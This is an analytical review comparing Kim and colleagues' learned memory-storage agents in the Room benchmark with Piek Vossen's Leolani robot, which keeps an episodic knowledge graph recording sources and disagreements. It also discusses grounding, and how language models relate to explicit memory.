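The training target has the same form as in 2023, but the value of the best next action now comes from a single fact in the next step. The two steps contain different facts, and sometimes different numbers of them, so the program pairs their facts at random and ignores any left over. Every fact from a step gets the same reward, whether or not it had anything to do with the answer, so the network can learn which kinds of fact are useful only by averaging over many steps. The authors describe the method as practical rather than theoretically complete.

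At this capacity, the learning agent answered 38.9 ± 3.1 questions correctly, against 32.0 ± 1.3 for the best fixed rule in the paper, which stores only facts that are not already in memory. Storing everything gave 29.7, and storing each fact with a probability of one half gave 22.4. The learning agent also scored higher than the best of the 27 combinations of rules in the revised benchmark manuscript, which reached 33.2 with 128 slots.

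Kim and colleagues then examined 560 decisions that a trained agent made over 100 steps of testing. It kept 98 of 100 facts about its own position, 58 of 60 locations of objects covered by the questions, and 68 of 400 links between rooms or between rooms and walls. The agent had learned to keep locations and drop most of the map. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping the facts that matter for navigation and for the questions. But the decisions don't show that the agent can tell which objects matter, because the three groups add up to all 560 decisions, so every object it saw was covered by the questions.

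This likely helps because the memory fills more slowly. By a rough count, an agent that stores everything fills 128 slots in about 23 steps and must then start deleting. The trained agent kept 40 percent of the facts, so its memory took about 57 steps to fill, and it could remember objects from much earlier in the run. The paper does not compare the trained agent with a similar handwritten rule that keeps every location and a fraction of the links.

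The result also depended heavily on the type of network. The successful one ignores the names of relations, such as "north" or "at location". Two networks that use them scored 13.6 and 13.8, well below storing facts at random. This suggests a problem in training them, since the additional information should not have made the task harder. The successful agent's network receives only the new facts, and adding the long-term memory lowered the score to 35.1. The agent therefore decides what to keep without checking what it already remembers, whereas the 2023 agent's network took in the contents of every store. The authors acknowledge that they tested one benchmark at one main capacity, and that they fixed the rules for answering, exploring and deleting to isolate the effect of the storage decision.

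### Learning which rule to follow

The July 2026 paper with the example about Sarah reverses this arrangement. The agent stores every observation and learns which of the three rules to use for answering, exploring and deleting at each step. With 512 slots, the best version answered 47.3 ± 1.0 questions correctly, against 46.3 for the best agents that did not learn, one of which chose its rules at random at every step. The International Semantic Web Conference accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting.

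Learning to choose thus gained the agent about one more correct answer per 100 questions, roughly the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues interpret this as support for learning which rule to apply, and say they chose 512 slots because this capacity reveals meaningful differences between strategies. But in their own benchmark manuscript, the best and worst of the 27 combinations of rules were only 1.3 points apart in the test with 512 slots, because the agent had room for nearly everything. With 128 slots they were 9.4 points apart, so learning to choose well could have raised the score much more at that capacity.

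## Vossen's robots and memory as a basis for grounded understanding

The Room gives its agents every fact as a finished triple. In Vossen's own research, a robot first has to extract facts from speech and camera images, and the people it deals with may be mistaken or disagree. He used the Spinoza Prize, a Dutch science award he won in 2013, to set up a research programme that his Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam profile lists as "Understanding of Language by Machines – an escape from the world of language". In practice, the escape means grounding, which is connecting words to the things, situations and people they refer to.

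### How Leolani stores a disagreement

Leolani is a program that runs on Pepper, a humanoid robot that can see, listen and talk. In *Leolani*, Vossen, Baez and colleagues (2018) set out to give the program what psychologists call a "theory of mind", the ability to recognise that other people's beliefs may be false or differ from one's own. To do this, they had the program store each claim separately from the people who made it.

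Their worked example is a short exchange about a man named Bram. Lenka tells the robot that Bram is laughing. From this sentence the program derives a claim,

(laugh, hasActor, Bram)

and gives it an identifier. It then adds a second record, called a mention, which links the claim to the exact characters of Lenka's sentence, to Lenka as the source and to the date. A third record holds her attitude: she confirms the claim but is uncertain and surprised. Selene now says that Bram is not laughing. The program does not store an opposite fact. It derives the same claim again and adds a mention by Selene, who denies it and is certain. When Lenka says that Selene is right, the program adds a second mention by Lenka, this time a denial. Her first statement stays where it was.

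The graph now contains one claim and three mentions of it. A query can return who denied the claim and who changed their mind, but the graph doesn't record whether Bram is actually laughing. If the camera recognises Bram's face, a program that reads facial expressions could add the robot's own view, for example that he looks sad, to those of Lenka and Selene.

Such records can also prompt the robot to speak. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, Lenka mentions that Bram likes romantic movies and then leaves. Bram comes in and says he likes science fiction movies. The program looks up what Bram likes, finds two answers, and has the robot say that it is surprised and repeat both claims with their sources. A person can like both kinds of film, but the program treats the two answers as a conflict because its designers assumed that the relation "likes" allows only one. How well it detects disagreements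 therefore depends on how well its designers chose such assumptions.

The program also does not always keep both sides of a disagreement. In another sample dialogue, the robot reports that it has seen a cat, and Bram replies that it was a rabbit. The program relabels the image as a rabbit and keeps using that label, even when the image recogniser gives "cat" a higher score. When Selene later asks whether it has ever seen a cat, the robot answers that it has not, and does not mention the disagreement.

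### Questions that come from gaps and conflicts

Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2019), in *A communicative robot to learn about us and the world*, turned these lookups into a general mechanism. When someone tells the robot something, the program compares the new statement with the rest of the graph and produces what they call "thoughts". One type is a gap. The program has a hand-made list of properties that people have, including a city where they live. If the graph has no city for Karla, the robot can ask her where she lives. Another type is an overlap. Once Karla says she lives in Paris, the robot can ask whether she knows Tom, who also lives there.

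The program now uses a stricter definition of conflict than in the film dialogue. It reports a conflict when it receives different answers for a relation that allows only one, such as Karla being born in both France and Japan, or when someone directly denies an earlier statement. The robot then asks the people involved for clarification. It can't resolve the conflict itself, and the researchers left that to a future version, which might consult trusted sources.

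Vossen and his colleagues gave each person a trust score, based on how much the robot has talked with them, how much it has learned from them and how many conflicts they have caused. None of these measures whether the person is right. Someone who corrects a common mistake causes conflicts, and a talkative person with wrong information may cause none if nobody else has mentioned the subject.

The robot could also go on asking questions forever, because each answer can introduce new people and things about which it lacks information. The researchers limited this by having the program choose at random among surplus questions and favour information that is recent or about the person present. By 2019 the robot had collected 296 statements in 164 conversations with 26 people. The conversations were system tests, and Vossen and colleagues did not evaluate their quality.

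### From recordings to the things they refer to

The next step was *EMISSOR* (Báez Santamaría, Baier and colleagues, 2021), which Kim and Vossen co-authored and which came out a year before their first joint paper on the Room. It describes a format and tools for recording interactions between people and robots. Sound, images and text go into separate files on a shared timeline. A person or a program then marks segments in them, such as a box around a face or a word in a sentence, and links each segment to an identifier in an episodic knowledge graph (eKG). A face in the video and a name in the text are linked to each other if they have the same identifier.

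The paper explains the purpose with an example. The camera first picks up a face that the program doesn't recognise, and then the face of a man called Carl, who asks, "Do you know my daughter Carla?" The program creates an identifier for Carla and stores that she is Carl's daughter. It may then go back to the first face and infer that it was hers.

This example illustrates most of Vossen's argument about memory and reference. The robot needs the sentence to learn that someone is a daughter, which no camera can show, and it needs the image to learn what Carla looks like. Because it saw the face before anyone mentioned Carla, it also needs a memory that it can reinterpret. Identifying that first face as Carla's is still a guess, since it could have been a visitor's.

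EMISSOR gave researchers a way to represent such links but few means of finding them automatically. Its basic script for identifying people took the first entry with a matching name, and its developers were still working on automatic linking. The recordings also involved no movement through space, whereas agents in the Room's later versions spend much of their time moving around.

*A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents* (Baier, Báez Santamaría and Vossen, 2025) describes the platform that grew out of this work. *A Modular Architecture for Creating Multimodal Agents* (Baier, Baez Santamaria and Vossen, 2022) presented a first version. Separate programs for tasks such as speech recognition and face recognition post their results to a shared message channel in chronological order. Each program reacts to certain kinds of message and posts its own interpretation, which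 other programs can use. Researchers can therefore replace one program without rebuilding the rest.

The eKG stores these interpretations across conversations. Baier and colleagues call it an explainable and controllable long-term memory. For them, control means that responses are transparent and faithful to explicitly defined goals, in contrast to flexibility, the ability to respond fluently in any context. A graph helps with control because a developer can look up which facts the robot had and where they came from, though those facts may still be wrong.

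### What Vossen says about language models, and how he uses them

In December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Vossen called it "a kind of parrot" in an interview with his university's magazine (de Jong, 2022, *Professor Piek Vossen*). He said that such systems "have no understanding of the world" and that a text they generate is "not about anything". He also said that a six-year-old was smarter, and that he would not use ChatGPT, mainly because he couldn't download it and build it into other software. He was speaking about the first ChatGPT, and the comparison with a six-year-old would be hard to defend for current models.

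In *Never Write Again?*, an undated Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam podcast, Vossen explained that a language model generalises over the texts it was trained on but keeps no index of the facts in them, so it may produce something that fits the pattern but is false. He thought it could do well when the user's input contained everything it needed, as when it summarises a text. He conceded that machine learning analyses language better than the hand-written grammars he was trained to work with.

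That last concession matters for his robots, because Leolani began with a hand-written grammar. His later work uses language models for the tasks they do well. *A Conversational Agent for Structured Diary Construction* (Vossen, Báez Santamaría and Baier, 2024) describes an agent that keeps a diary for patients by talking with them. If a patient named Carl mentions a disappointing lunch at home with Carla, language models extract the event and his feelings about it, and the program stores both in the eKG. The graph has no entry for what they ate, so the program selects that gap and a language model words a question about it. The researchers expect this combination to lower the risk of hallucination, in which a model confidently produces false statements. They had built only a scripted first version and had not yet tested it.

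The design fits what Vossen said in the podcast. He says language models lack an index of facts, and the graph serves as one and supplies the relevant facts as input. His published objection had also become narrower by then. *The Role of Personal Perspectives in Open-Domain Dialogue* (Báez Santamaría, Krause and colleagues, 2023), a position paper he co-wrote, grants that neural dialogue systems are good at finding suitable responses but faults their imprecise memory and lack of transparency. A year later, *Extracting triples from dialogues for conversational social agents* (Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2024) said that language models "excel" at social conversation, while the knowledge exchanged "remains implicit". This objection concerns how a system stores what it has learned, and it is much weaker than the claim that the system's words are about nothing.

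Making the knowledge explicit was difficult. Vossen and colleagues compared five ways of turning conversation into triples, including the downloadable language model Llama 3.2. On single utterances, the highest precision (the share of extracted items that were correct) was 51 percent for complete triples and 69 percent for individual parts of a triple. Scores were much lower when a fact was spread over several turns, as when the question "do you have kids?" is followed by "no i sadly do not". To store this correctly, a program has to combine the subject from one speaker's turn with the other speaker's question and add a denial.

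Lenka's "Yes, you are right" is a fact of this kind, so the tidy graph in the 2018 example depends on a step that was still unreliable six years later. Each claim links back to the original words, so someone can check a doubtful triple against what the speaker said. But a robot that talks with people all day would produce many doubtful triples for someone to check.

Recognising a conflict is also hard. In *Human-Agent Co-Construction of Episodic Memories* (2025), Kniele, Donatelli and colleagues, with Vossen as last author, used five wordless comics, each described once by a person and once by Google's Gemini model. They asked Gemini to classify the details in each pair of descriptions as overlapping, complementary or conflicting. For one comic, one description had two spies walking to a table "shoulder to shoulder", while the other had them wrestling each other there. Gemini classified the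 two versions as complementary, but both human annotators judged them to be in conflict.

The annotators often disagreed with each other too. Their agreement on which passages contained errors was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose only to 0.38 after one of them saw a partner's annotations. This was a small pilot, with five comics and four annotators, but it suggests that a rule like "one birthplace per person" covers only the easy cases, and that many others have no agreed answer for a program to learn. Kniele and colleagues propose that the agent ask the person, which is also what Leolani does.

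### One pillbox in two memories

EMISSOR's sample recording features a robot similar to the pill-reminder robot of the 2023 paper. In the recording, set in a home for the elderly, Carl tells the robot, Leolani, that he cannot find his pillbox. Leolani detects it under the table and tells him, and he confirms that he has found it.

In the Room, the agent would receive the central fact as (Carl's pillbox, AtLocation, table, 42). The fact would be true, and the agent would only have to decide whether and where to store it. Leolani has to recognise Carl's speech, find a box in the camera image and work out that this is the box he means, and it can go wrong at each step. The resulting graph records that Carl did not know where the box was, while the robot's camera showed it under the table.

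| | Room agent (2023) | Vossen's robots |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Finished facts, always true | Speech and images that programs must interpret |
| Source of a fact | No record | The speaker or sensor |
| Facts that disagree | The latest event wins or, without one, the strongest general fact | Usually all stay, with their sources |
| Choice of what to store | Learned from rewards | Rules that the researchers wrote |
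| Deletion | Whenever a store is full | No rule in the 2018 and 2019 papers |

If Carla later said she had moved the pillbox to the cupboard, the robot's graph could store her claim alongside what the camera saw, and the robot could say that it knew of the move only from her. The Room agent could store the new location, but only as if it had seen the box there itself.

In their 2022 paper, Kim and colleagues said they wanted to handle conflict and trust, which are central to Leolani. Their two cooperating agents believed the later sighting, which works when all observations are true and differ only in age but fails when the later speaker is mistaken.

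Leolani doesn't forget in the way the Room agent does. When Lenka changes her mind, her old statement stays in memory. When the robot returns to a room and finds fewer chairs than before, the missing ones "still exist in the brain", as Vossen and colleagues put it. Kniele and colleagues describe the capacity of such external stores as nearly unlimited and treat this as an advantage over human memory. The closest thing to forgetting is a filter in the 2018 version. The robot constantly detected objects but stored only those that people referred to in conversation. This filter was written by hand, whereas the Room agent learns what to keep. With the filter, the robot would have lost the pillbox if it had seen it before anyone mentioned it.

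An agent that deletes nothing doesn't have to choose what to store, but it still has to choose what to say. The diary agent's graph produces far more possible questions than a patient would tolerate, and the researchers plan to use reinforcement learning to choose among them. That would make it more like Kim's agents, though it would learn what to ask rather than what to remember. People may also later want some of what they said about each other and their health removed from the graph, which is a reason to forget that doesn't arise in the Room.

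The two memories could make up for each other's weaknesses. If the Room agent kept the source of each fact, it could mark an answer based on an object's usual place as a guess instead of presenting it as a memory. The robot's graph has no learned way to decide which of thousands of statements to keep. This is an inference from the two designs. The 2023 paper makes no argument about grounding, and its agents receive words that somebody else has already connected to things.

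### Whether grounding needs a body or several senses

A critic of Vossen's 2022 remarks could point out that people talk sensibly about things they have never perceived. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. People who have been blind from birth use colour words competently. If a speaker can borrow reference from a community, a language model trained on that community's texts might be able to as well. The example of Carl's daughter supports the critic, since the robot can learn only from language that she is his daughter.

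There is also evidence that models can learn more than word patterns from text alone. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that a simple formula could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of Llama 2, a model trained on text. If understanding the world includes having a rough map of it, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a system has no understanding of the world. Many current models also take input other than text. Kniele and colleagues, for example, had Gemini describe the comics directly from the pictures.

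Vossen's position answers part of this well. A model may have learned from text what pillboxes are and where people tend to keep them, but it can't have learned from its training text where Carl's pillbox is this afternoon. When Carl says "I can't find it", a listener needs information about the present situation, and often about earlier ones, to connect "it" to one particular object. Putnam's elm example doesn't help here, because it relies on knowledge held by a community of speakers, and no such community knows where Carl left his pills.

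This answer doesn't require a body, though, or more than one sense. A fixed camera could locate the pillbox, or Carla could text its location. The diary agent accepts typed answers and doesn't need to see the lunch it asks about. Vossen and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on the patient's account of what happened. His own systems therefore support a more modest claim than the one in the 2022 interview: to talk about particular things, a system needs some source of information about the current situation and a memory of past ones. A robot with a camera can also check what people tell it.

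The answer also doesn't show that the memory has to be a graph. The identifier for Carl is only a symbol, and the program that recognises his face ties it to the man. The graph records grounding that other components have done. A language model with a camera and a written log might do the same job. *REMem* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now combines earlier chats with saved memories, which the system that Vossen dismissed could not do. Even so, *REMem* finds that memory in language agents "remains mainly semantic", and that they are still poor at recollecting and reasoning about past interactions. Its method, which builds an explicit episodic memory, beat the previous best by 3.4 percentage points on recollection and 13.4 on reasoning.

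That result supports Vossen's preference for explicit records of events, but it doesn't show how elaborate they need to be. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) reports that ENGRAM, which simply divides memory into episodic, semantic and procedural memory (memory for how to do things), performed about as well as more complex systems. The Leolani papers of 2018 and 2019 do not compare a robot that records its sources with one that doesn't. A fair test would give one language model the same conversations twice, once with the eKG and once with plain transcripts, and ask it who had said what and who had changed their mind.
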